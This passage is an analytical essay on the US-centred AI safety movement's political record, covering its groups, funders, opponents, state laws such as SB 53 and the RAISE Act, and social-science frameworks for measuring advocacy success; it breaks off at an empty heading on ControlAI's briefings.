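# Has the AI safety movement succeeded politically? What counts as success in AI policy advocacy, the record, and explanations for the shortfall

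## Who the AI safety movement is and what it has asked for

The AI safety movement is the loose set of organisations, funders and individuals who want governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They worry mainly that people will use AI to carry out large-scale biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and that humans will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers worried about both long before 2023, but most of the political effort, including lobbying, street protests and campaign spending, has come since then. The movement is centred in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and has a smaller presence in Britain and Brussels.

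People who know the movement well disagree about whether it has worked. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Brad Carson, a co-founder of the pro-regulation funding group Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", NDTV Profit reported. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht had earlier compared the movement to a football team "down 7-21 at half-time" and said it lacked political leverage and needed a new strategy. In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, he still found Congress "nowhere to be seen" on AI. Earlier that year, some people inside the movement were publicly asking whether they had already lost.

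These verdicts don't strictly conflict, because Carson was counting seats and Leicht was looking at what the movement could get a government to do. A movement can gain friendly legislators without getting a law passed, or get one passed that half its members think is too weak to matter. Success is even harder to judge because the groups involved want quite different policies, and people don't agree on which groups belong to the movement.

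### The groups, their funders and their opponents

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that also works on nuclear and biological dangers, organised the best-known early action, an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024). The Center for AI Safety followed that year with a letter on extinction risk. Its separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes its purpose in terms of national security, as keeping the US ahead in AI while guarding against threats from it.

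Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth organisation, and it now lobbies in state capitals and in Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington group that works on technology policy more broadly, and Carson is one of its donors. ControlAI, which had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, briefs legislators in Britain and the US and wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. PauseAI organises protests and wants to halt the training of more powerful models.

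Much of the field's early money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It has paid for AI safety work since 2015, largely from the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Election money came later. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit under US tax law, which means it may campaign on issues without naming its donors. It works with three political committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, and had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its priorities include export controls on AI chips and more public visibility into AI companies (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026).

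The movement's chief opponent in elections is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. According to Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity, and it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The group presents itself as open to some regulation, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto promised support for a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails" in a statement quoted in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. In practice, its donors want light federal rules in place of state ones. The Trump White House has wanted much the same, and David Sacks, its adviser on AI, has been the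 movement's most visible critic there.

The movement uses both insider and outsider advocacy. Insiders seek influence through briefings, expert advice, staff placements and lobbying, while outsiders use protests, mass campaigns, media and appeals to voters. Insiders dominated for years. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes advocates taking jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, and turning to protests and hunger strikes only in the past couple of years. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, said the protests stay small partly because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Insiders don't always ask for less than outsiders. ControlAI asks for about as much as anyone, and its main method is the private briefing, though it also helps constituents write to their representatives.

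### A ladder of demands

The demands can be roughly ordered from least to most constraining for frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models).

1. Transparency and incident reporting. Developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act belong here.
2. Independent testing. Somebody outside the company checks its safety practices. Encode's *Our values and priorities* recounts how industry lobbied an audit clause out of SB 53, after which Encode lobbied to restore it in Illinois, whose SB 315 requires third-party audits. California later set up a framework for outside assessments, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.
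3. Liability. Developers answer in court for harm that their models cause. FLI asks for this, and PauseAI would extend it to crimes that users commit with a model.
4. Licensing, or a power to block. A developer needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model, or the government can step in and stop it. FLI wants licences.
5. A pause. FLI's request has grown from six months in 2023 to a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. In October 2025 it gathered scientists and public figures as far apart as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon behind a prohibition that would last until there is scientific consensus on safety, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). PauseAI (2024) draws its line lower, at GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Any system with more than 10^12 parameters, or more than 10^25 arithmetic operations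 in its training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's, would have to wait until someone could guarantee its safety.
6. An international treaty. PauseAI's argument for one is that no country will give up its competitive advantage for long if others don't, so it proposes an agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. The version that Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, would also restrict AI research itself. Scher concedes that verifying compliance would be hard.

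The order is rough. Liability is hard to place because it stops nothing in advance, yet the prospect of ruinous damages might change a company's behaviour more than an audit would. ControlAI combines the top two rungs by calling for a global ban. It has also drafted a national bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament. Bills of that type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

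Groups in the movement ask for different amounts of regulation, so they can judge the same law differently, as with SB 53. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025), FLI's head of US policy, applauded the governor for signing "vital legislation", and FLI presented the law as a landmark for the movement. Within two months, ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks verification and only requires companies to keep to their own published commitments. ControlAI declines to support policies that don't address the extinction risk from superintelligence. By that standard SB 53 is close to irrelevant, because a disclosure law doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

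FLI wants far more than SB 53 delivers, yet it was the most favorable toward the law of the three groups. So how much a group wants doesn't by itself determine its verdict on a law. It also matters whether the group sees the law as a first step or as the final settlement. ARI called SB 53 a first step but objected to making that step the rule for the whole country. Encode sees its own compromises as first steps, and the audit clause it lost in California and won in Illinois is decent evidence for that view, at least in that one case.

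### Where the movement ends

Anthropic is the hardest case because it is a frontier developer that also pays for advocacy. It has given Public First Action $40 million in two donations, on the condition that none of it goes to influencing elections (Anthropic 2026). Besides transparency, it asks for independent evaluation, civil penalties, and ultimately a way for governments to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models, which puts it on the fourth rung. Its staff have also given as individuals. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* identifies Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, as one of the donors to Public First's political committees.

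The movement's critics count Anthropic as part of it. Sacks has accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it seeks rules that suit itself. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* defines the movement most broadly, including Anthropic, Encode, their funders and several research groups. Much of its evidence consists of shared donors, past jobs and old forum accounts, which shows that these people know one another but not that they coordinated.

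Some activists don't consider Anthropic part of the movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside the company's San Francisco office, and Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says every frontier company is in "the same race to the bottom". Other groups keep their distance from AI companies by limiting whose money they accept. ARI takes no corporate funding, and Encode refuses gifts from executives at top AI companies as well.

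If Anthropic counts as part of the AI safety movement, the movement is rich and includes a developer of frontier AI. But its record then includes building the systems it warns about, and safety measures at Anthropic no longer count as concessions that advocates won from industry. If Anthropic doesn't count, the movement is a handful of modest nonprofits with one very large donor, and part of the industry supported them when they won.

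Opponents of data centres have won clear victories, but the AI safety movement may not be able to claim them. In the November 2026 elections, voters sided against data centres in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. If these campaigners counted as part of the movement, 2026 would look like a heavy defeat for the industry. The Center for AI Safety would benefit from claiming them, but it gives reasons not to. The campaigns have mostly been about noise, electricity bills and the local environment, and companies can build elsewhere or improve models without adding computing power. ControlAI refuses outright to support moratoriums on data centres.

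Child-safety groups are closer allies. Qureshi describes Encode's coalition as a mix of "family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors, and AI safety researchers". The clearest federal success of such alliances is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to spread sexual deepfakes. ARI's *Advocacy with an Impact* ranks it as the most significant federal AI safety law. That description is fair only if "AI safety" covers any harm done with AI, because the Act has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The other federal enactments on Encode's list are items in defence bills, the main one a rule that only a human decision may launch a nuclear weapon. Parents' groups also have aims of their own. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who speaks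 of a "pro-family and child-safety movement" with its own policy ideas.

Under the definition at the start, membership depends on aim, so data-centre and child-safety campaigners are allies at most, unless they also campaign on catastrophic risk. Anthropic is harder to classify because its lobbying is part of the movement, but its business is part of what the movement wants governments to restrain.

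### How American laws pass, and the main dates

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger predecessor of SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Sen. Scott Wiener's office, Newsom then convened a group of experts to recommend workable rules. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented SB 53 as a step towards the principles in the group's report.

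Federal law is harder to make. The House and the Senate must both pass a bill, the president can veto it, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a determined minority. According to NDTV Profit, this means an opponent can stop or dilute a federal bill much more easily than advocates can pass one. The same obstacles protect the movement when its opponents need a bill. Those opponents have mostly wanted preemption, a federal rule that overrides state law, although under "floor preemption" stricter state laws survive. Both sides therefore try to attach their proposals to bills that Congress can't easily drop, such as the annual defence bill or a budget bill. One type of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

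A president can also act alone by executive order, but the next president can rescind it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. The members of Congress first elected in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI publishes its letter for a six-month pause | Future of Life Institute |
| October 2023 | Biden issues an executive order on AI | Transformer |
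| Autumn 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit | PauseAI |
| 2024 | The EU passes its AI Act | Transformer |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Sen. Scott Wiener's office |
| May 2025 | Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act | ARI |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a 10-year ban on state AI laws | ARI |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | Transformer |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | California Governor's Office |
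| 22 October 2025 | FLI releases its statement against superintelligence | Bloomberg |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Transformer |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic announces its first $20 million for Public First Action | Axios |
| June 2026 | Alex Bores, lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, loses a primary for Congress | Transformer |
| 28 July 2026 | AI company employees publish Pacing the Frontier, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development | The Stanford Review |
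| 3 November 2026 | Midterm elections | NDTV Profit |

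## What counts as success in policy advocacy

Advocates can win at one stage of policymaking and lose at the next, getting a meeting with a minister but no bill, or a law that no agency enforces. Sociologists therefore break policymaking into steps. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) separates getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping a bill's content, passing the bill and implementing it. The list for AI safety has to be longer, because people also cite friendly officials, defeated bills and a safer world as signs of success.

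| Meaning of success | What has to happen | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Policymakers hear the group out | Whether they act on what they hear |
| Agenda-setting | Officials take the issue up as something to decide, for instance in a hearing or a bill | What they decide |
| Positions | Particular officials or candidates commit themselves to what the group wants | Whether they keep to it when it costs them something |
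| Enactment | A proposal becomes law | How much dilution it suffered on the way |
| Defensive success | A change that the group opposes doesn't happen | Whether it would have failed anyway, and whether opponents will try again |
| Implementation | Agencies write the rules, companies follow them and somebody checks | Whether the rules do any good |
| Durability | The policy survives later governments, courts and lobbying | Whether the rules do any good |
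| Final outcome | The harm that the group fears becomes less likely | How much of the change the group caused |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at a later one, and groups sometimes skip stages. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) give the example of the Equal Rights Amendment. Its supporters never got it into the US Constitution, but the courts later delivered much of what they had wanted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, passed as a celebrated bipartisan achievement and was then gradually undone. It lacked what Teles and Schmitt, borrowing a term from the political scientist Eric Patashnik, call "policy durability". Airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide had it, despite strong initial opposition. Biden's executive order on AI did not, and lasted only until the next president took office.

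People in the movement care most about the final outcome, which nobody can observe directly. Catastrophes are rare, so a decade without one is weak evidence that a law was responsible. People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a given law reduced it.

### Gamson's two tests

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known attempt to define success for political outsiders, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He drew a random sample of 53 from the hundreds of American groups that mounted a challenge between 1800 and 1945, and applied two tests to each. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes the tests as whether the group's antagonists came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests", and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or in its aftermath.

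A group that passed both tests got what Gamson called a full response, and a group that passed neither had collapsed. A group was co-opted if its opponents accepted it but gave it nothing, and preempted if they granted what it wanted but refused to deal with it. Preemption in this sense is unrelated to federal rules overriding state ones.

*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports Gamson's finding that 49 percent of the groups he studied won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and centralised organisations did better than ones that split into factions. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents, rather than win something from them, usually lost. Gamson also found that groups that used violence succeeded more often, although studies of strikes in the United States and Italy suggested the opposite.

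Other sociologists reanalysed his data, and most of them agreed in emphasising what groups themselves control. But Jack Goldstone, as Giugni recounts, found that organisation and tactics made no difference, and that challengers won when there was a broad national crisis. If he was right, a group's record reflects when it happened to campaign more than how well it campaigned.

Gamson's acceptance test has become less useful because democratic governments now recognise almost any organised group, and Amenta and colleagues report that scholars seldom use it. That is a reason to be wary of treating access as evidence of success. A movement whose experts often testify but whose bills fail looks a lot like Gamson's co-opted groups.

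The new-advantages test has a different problem. It works well when a movement has one clear goal, such as the vote for women, but a group with far-reaching aims can fall well short of them and still change a great deal. In the 1930s the Townsend Plan, a mass organisation of elderly Americans, demanded pensions of $200 a month and never got them, so it would fail Gamson's test. Yet Amenta and colleagues cite findings that the legislators it endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programmes.

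### Influence on a scale of 0 to 100

The policy a group gets can differ from the effect the group had on it. Suppose regulation is scored on a scale from 0, the law as it is today, to 100, the strictest regulation anyone has proposed. Advocates want 90, and the legislature passes a law at 30. Without their advocacy, it would have passed one at 20, so they moved the law by 10 points.

A purist in the group compares the outcome with what the group wanted and sees a shortfall of 60 points, while its fundraiser compares it with existing law and sees a gain of 30. Political scientists use "preference attainment" for how close the outcome came to the group's wishes, whoever brought it about. The group's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which here is 10 points.

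Now suppose that the legislature passes nothing and the law stays at 0. The advocates' opponents had a bill that would have stripped out existing rules and taken the law to minus 20, and the advocates stopped it. Their influence is 20 points, twice what it was when a new law passed. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, likewise argues that groups lobbying against other lobbies have influence when they avoid a worse outcome, even if the outcome moves no closer to what they want. The Senate's 2025 vote against a ban on state AI laws is the movement's best-known candidate for this kind of success.

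| Invented case | Advocates want | Outcome | Outcome without them | Shortfall | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak law | 90 | 30 | 20 | 60 | +10 |
| No visible change | 90 | 0 | −20 | 90 | +20 |
| A lucky win | 90 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| A backlash | 90 | 10 | 20 | 80 | −10 |

Ranked from smallest shortfall to largest, the lucky win comes first and the blocked bill last, but the blocked bill comes first when the cases are ranked by influence. The backlash can also happen, since Amenta and colleagues point out that challengers can do worse than fail, for instance by provoking repression.

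The scale is flawed because it treats all points as equal. To a group like ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban, a gain from 20 to 30 may be worth nothing, even if it is real. Someone else may think that the first 30 points, which might cover disclosure and incident reports, bring most of the benefit. The two can agree on how much influence the movement had and still disagree about whether it succeeded.

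The numbers measure how strict the law is, not whether it is good. An opponent of AI regulation can accept that advocates moved the law by 10 points and still think the change was harmful. American temperance campaigners persuaded the country to put a ban on alcohol into its Constitution in 1919, and the country repealed it in 1933. Theirs must count as one of the most effective campaigns in US history, but whether Prohibition was a good idea is a separate question. The same is true of AI safety laws. The two questions are connected only when we judge success by the final outcome, because whether a law makes AI less dangerous depends on whether its supporters were right about the danger and the remedy.

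### How researchers estimate influence

In a real case, we can observe that the law passed at 30, but we can only infer that it would otherwise have passed at 20. Dür describes three ways to make that inference.

Process tracing follows the causal chain from a group's demands to a policy decision. The researcher establishes what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and how much of what it wanted appeared in the final text. Maria Green Cowles used this method to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Her evidence was the industrialists' access to decision-makers, the reappearance of their ideas in the decisions, and the timing.

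The method is good at ruling out rival explanations in a single case. It works less well when lobbying happens in private, because a missing link in the evidence may only mean that nobody wrote anything down. Interviews don't fix this, since lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging influence. Dür cites a study of an oil shippers' forum that prevented a European compensation fund it had vehemently opposed, yet the study concluded that the forum wasn't particularly influential. And a handful of cases, which usually come from the most contentious disputes, can't support a general rule.

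Researchers measure attributed influence by asking people, usually in a survey, who was influential. This is cheap and covers every channel of influence, including those that leave no documents, but it measures reputation rather than actual influence. In European trade policy, nongovernmental organisations complained that business had all the power, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the nongovernmental organisations. Both sides in American AI politics have similar reasons to describe the other as powerful, so neither side's testimony is strong evidence on its own.

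Researchers can also compare outcomes with preferences over many decisions and infer influence from how closely they match. Schneider and Baltz did this for 15 legislative proposals from the European Commission. They measured how far the lead ministry's opening position was from a group's ideal, then subtracted the distance between that ideal and the final national position. In the invented example, where the group's ideal is 90, a ministry that opens at 20 and ends at 30 gives 70 minus 60, which is the correct answer of 10.

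This calculation gives the wrong answer when officials anticipate the lobbying. If the ministry has already heard from the advocates and opens at 40, and industry then bargains it down to 30, the result is now 50 minus 60, or minus 10, although the advocates' true influence is still plus 10. So dilution doesn't by itself show that advocates failed, because they may be the reason the first draft was strong. This matters for a law like SB 53, which lost its audit clause before it reached the governor.

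Preference attainment has other weaknesses. Groups may ask for 90 hoping to get 40, so their stated position isn't a reliable guide to what they want. If the outcome is 40, a moderate group that asked for 35 looks far more successful than one that asked for 90, even if the moderates did nothing. Dür suspects that this explains an odd result for the 1992 climate convention, in which researchers rated the United States only slightly more influential than the oil-exporting countries. A group also gets credit for the effect of public opinion when the public wanted the same thing. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, by Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, uses simulations and European data to show that the choice of formula also affects the results.

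Dür advises combining methods, since process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it. He admits that this leaves open what to do when their results conflict. An experiment can, in principle, supply the missing counterfactual. *Responding to whom?* gave more than 2,000 Danish and Dutch politicians descriptions of policy proposals and tested how the positions of interest groups and the public affected their votes. Public support had a large effect. Interest groups' positions had a smaller one, mostly when the politician already leaned toward the group's side. But the proposals were invented, so voting on them had no consequences for the politicians.

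### Issues that never come up

All of this concerns decisions that somebody made. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has a second face, which people exercise by keeping an issue off the agenda. A company that can prevent a bill from getting a hearing doesn't need to defeat it. Steven Lukes added a third face in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the powerful may shape what people want, so that nobody thinks to complain.

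The second face of power can hide influence on either side. Dür imagines a researcher who watches a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had shaped the text before the Commission published it. Business also has influence without asking for anything, because governments worry about where it will invest. A list of AI bills and their outcomes would not show either effect, or any hostile bill that a legislator never wrote for fear of the reaction.

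Anyone can claim credit for the absence of a bill, so such a claim deserves belief only if there is some trace, such as a leaked draft or a sponsor who says why they gave up. Opponents' behaviour can offer another clue. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) argues that defenders of existing policy often mobilise only once a challenge has a real chance of succeeding. If so, the money Leading the Future has raised is some evidence that its donors took the threat of regulation seriously, though they may have overestimated it.

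### Good bets that fail

A campaign can also be worth running even if it fails. In *Assessing Advocacy*, Huttner, Blau and Barkhorn define a campaign's contribution as the probability of success with it minus the probability without it. They multiply that difference by the policy's benefit and divide by the campaign's cost. Their main example is a coalition that wanted to limit oil shale leasing in the western United States. They estimated that the Western Energy Project's involvement raised the odds of success from about one in five to about one in two, which still left the effort about as likely to fail as to succeed.

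Two hypothetical campaigns cost $2 million each. The cautious one seeks a disclosure rule worth 5 points on the scale and raises its chances of passing from 60 to 90 percent, for an expected gain of 1.5 points. The bold one seeks a licensing law worth 40 points and raises its chances from 5 to 15 percent, for an expected gain of 4 points. The bold campaign is the better bet, even though it will fail 85 percent of the time. A donor who funded ten independent campaigns like it would have about a one in five chance of seeing them all fail. When such a law does pass, there is a one in three chance that it would have passed without the campaign.

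This reasoning can excuse any failure. The probabilities usually come from the people who ran or funded the campaign, and after a defeat they have a strong incentive to say it was always a long shot. It would help to have estimates written down in advance and to judge enough campaigns together that luck begins to cancel out.

### Trained judgment or objective measurement

Teles and Schmitt build their approach on the second of these. They were writing for foundations that were used to evaluating clinics and job-training classes and wanted to evaluate advocacy the same way. They think this can't work, and their main example is a pair of American campaigns that ended in 2010. Supporters of health care reform and supporters of a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions both had years of preparation, a great deal of money and allies in business. Congress passed health care reform, but cap-and-trade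 never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mainly dumb luck.

Advocacy is also hard to evaluate because tactics stop working once opponents learn to counter them, which leaves no fixed set of best practices to judge a group by. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everybody did it. Any large victory has many contributors, and each will claim to have been decisive. Meeting an interim goal can also be a misleading sign of progress, since a modest early law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

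So they regard evaluation as "a form of trained judgment", closer to an intelligence analyst's work than to a clinical trial. They think a funder should place many different bets, accept that most will fail, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. Their most radical suggestion is to evaluate advocates instead of campaigns. A funder would assess whether an organisation can read a political situation, change course and keep talented people, and whether others in its field listen to it. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles added that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success", because a terrible strategy can succeed by luck.

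Two published replies defend measurement. Holley, Carr and King, in *Advocacy Isn't Soft*, describe how the Walton Family Foundation evaluates its grants. Each grantee states in advance who will achieve what, how much of it, by when, and what evidence will show it. Their main example is *The Widget Effect*, a report on teacher evaluation that the foundation helped fund and the US education secretary cited in a speech soon after its release. For a later report, they counted press coverage and downloads.

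This measure is objective, but it measures the wrong thing. A citation by a cabinet secretary is good evidence of access and perhaps of agenda-setting, but it doesn't show whether policy changed, or whether he would have said much the same without the report. Teles calls counts of downloads "vanity metrics". The advance commitment is the valuable part of the Walton method, because it prevents a group from redefining success afterward.

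Huttner, Blau and Barkhorn make the stronger reply because they try to estimate the counterfactual. They score a campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions, including an open policy window, a capable leader, a mobilised public and champions inside government. They average the scores within each of three stages (agenda-setting, adoption and implementation) and multiply the results, so that strength at one stage can't make up for weakness at another. If each stage has an even chance, the whole campaign has one chance in eight. They concede that the scores are still opinions and expect large margins of error. The formula adds consistency, which keeps an evaluator from putting too much weight on whatever worked last time.

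The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Records can show that a hearing took place or that a clause survived, but deciding what would have happened otherwise takes judgment, even with a formula. The weakness of Teles and Schmitt's approach is that outsiders can't easily check the evaluator's judgment. Teles and Schmitt warn that leaders with close personal ties tend to rate one another too generously, and AI safety is a small field in which many donors, grantees and experts know one another.

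### Long horizons and short timelines

A more specific problem with applying Teles and Schmitt's advice to this movement is that their model cases took decades, while many people in AI safety expect dangerous systems within years. These people would consider a treaty worthless if it came after the danger. Leicht also assumes that the movement has time left when he puts the score at "7-21 at half-time".

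The usual approach is to weight a strategy's payoff by the chance that it comes before the danger does. Someone who gives even odds that the danger arrives within five years should halve the value of a strategy that pays off only in the tenth. That strategy may still be better than a quick campaign, but only if its payoff would be more than twice as large. On this view, the movement can reasonably pursue long-term strategies, but how much to discount them depends on a forecast that its members dispute.

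Patience in Teles and Schmitt's sense is compatible with fast progress. They observe that an issue can sit off the agenda for years and then move abruptly, which favors groups that have a bill and allies ready. If such opportunities came at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one within five years would be roughly 40 percent, so readiness has value even to people in a hurry. But while a group is waiting, readiness is very hard to distinguish from failure, and an advocate can keep saying that the moment hasn't come until it is too late to matter.

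People with short timelines therefore have to rely more on early signs, such as officials' commitments and draft bills, which are the weakest predictors of whether a law will follow.

### How often lobbying changes policy

Any verdict also needs a base rate, since a movement that wins a third of its fights might be doing badly or unusually well. The best one for Washington comes from Baumgartner and colleagues, who took a random sample of registered lobbying organisations, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. Most earlier research had looked at famous fights, which tend to be the ones where something happened. The lobbyists' answers produced a list of 98 issues, from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. Baumgartner and colleagues identified 214 sides (sets of people who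 wanted the same result) on these issues and 2,221 advocates, about 40 percent of whom worked in government. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues for about four years from 1999.

Little happened on most of the issues studied. Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* reports that lobbyists who wanted to change policy had a 40 percent success rate over four years. The Progressive Policy Institute quotes a finding that policy changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. Wanting to keep the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

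Baumgartner and colleagues found that advocates' resources did little to predict whether they got what they wanted. The study correlated several kinds of resources, including lobbying budgets, campaign donations and membership, with four measures of success, and none of the correlations reached 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers compared the sides on each issue, the side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. Allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, were the only resource that helped a side fairly consistently.

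They don't conclude that money is useless. Rich groups often had allies with little money, and allies win or lose together. Heavy lobbying by one side also tends to provoke heavy lobbying by the other. Something similar may hold in Brussels. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found business less successful overall than citizen groups. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, by contrast, argue that US policy follows the wishes of the affluent and of organised business. Both accounts could be true if the rich lose half of the fights that take place and prevent many others from starting.

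The 40 percent figure is probably too high a benchmark for AI safety, because many of the sampled issues were minor and a licensing system for frontier developers would be a major change. The figure also describes federal lobbying 25 years ago, whereas the movement's main laws have come from the states. It covers only attempts to change policy. When the movement defends existing law in Congress, it is more likely to win than lose, so a win there is less impressive than a new statute.

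Research on social movements is far more encouraging, though sociologists prefer to study movements that mattered. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles covering 54 cases, and in all but four cases researchers found that the movement had some positive effect on policy or another political outcome. Researchers found little or no influence in only three of the 24 cases that concerned labour, black civil rights or feminism, but weak, no or negative influence in 13 of the other 30. Protest also had most of its influence at the agenda-setting stage and much less once legislators were settling the details. The review lists the kinds of policy that movements find hardest to shift, including policies with a great deal of money or power at stake and policies that touch on military matters. Both descriptions fit AI closely.

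## Access to policymakers and their public support

The movement has its best record in gaining access to policymakers, which it did early. Orpheus and hath recount in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* how one advocate held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. That November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models, and the Biden administration announced an American counterpart the same week.

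The international AI summits moved away from safety within two years. France, which hosted in February 2025, dropped "safety" from the title, and Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Britain and the United States also removed the word from the names of their AI institutes that year.

The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, has otherwise prospered. It has outlasted two prime ministers, and under voluntary agreements OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let its researchers examine models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The American institute survives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping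 point* (2026). People from the movement's training programmes also still move into government. GovAI, a research group that prepares people for AI policy careers, lists the US Senate and the British institute among the places its alumni went in 2025.

### The complaint about hidden influence

Such placements had already drawn criticism. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Two months later, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. Critics objected that a billionaire's money had placed people preoccupied with speculative catastrophes alongside the officials writing the rules. They feared this would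 draw attention away from present harms and help the leading AI companies shut out competitors.

The complaint about hidden influence has some merit, since aides decide much of what reaches a legislator's desk and voters rarely know who pays them. But a fellow's salary is evidence only of access, and Congress has still passed no testing or licensing law for frontier models. Biden's executive order on AI is a better example of hidden influence because insiders shaped its text, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

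Opponents also organised. Politico's 2024 follow-up, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, had held months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really that dangerous. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, who had declared himself "freaked out" in 2023 and called for regulation, now wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

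This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that heavy lobbying by one side tends to provoke the other, though companies facing possible licensing rules would probably have lobbied anyway. The news stories gave those companies a useful argument, that the safety advocates were the special interest. Sacks and the Stanford Review have since used versions of it. This argument hurts insiders more than protesters, because a briefing has little influence once the listener stops seeing the expert as disinterested.

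### ControlAI's briefings

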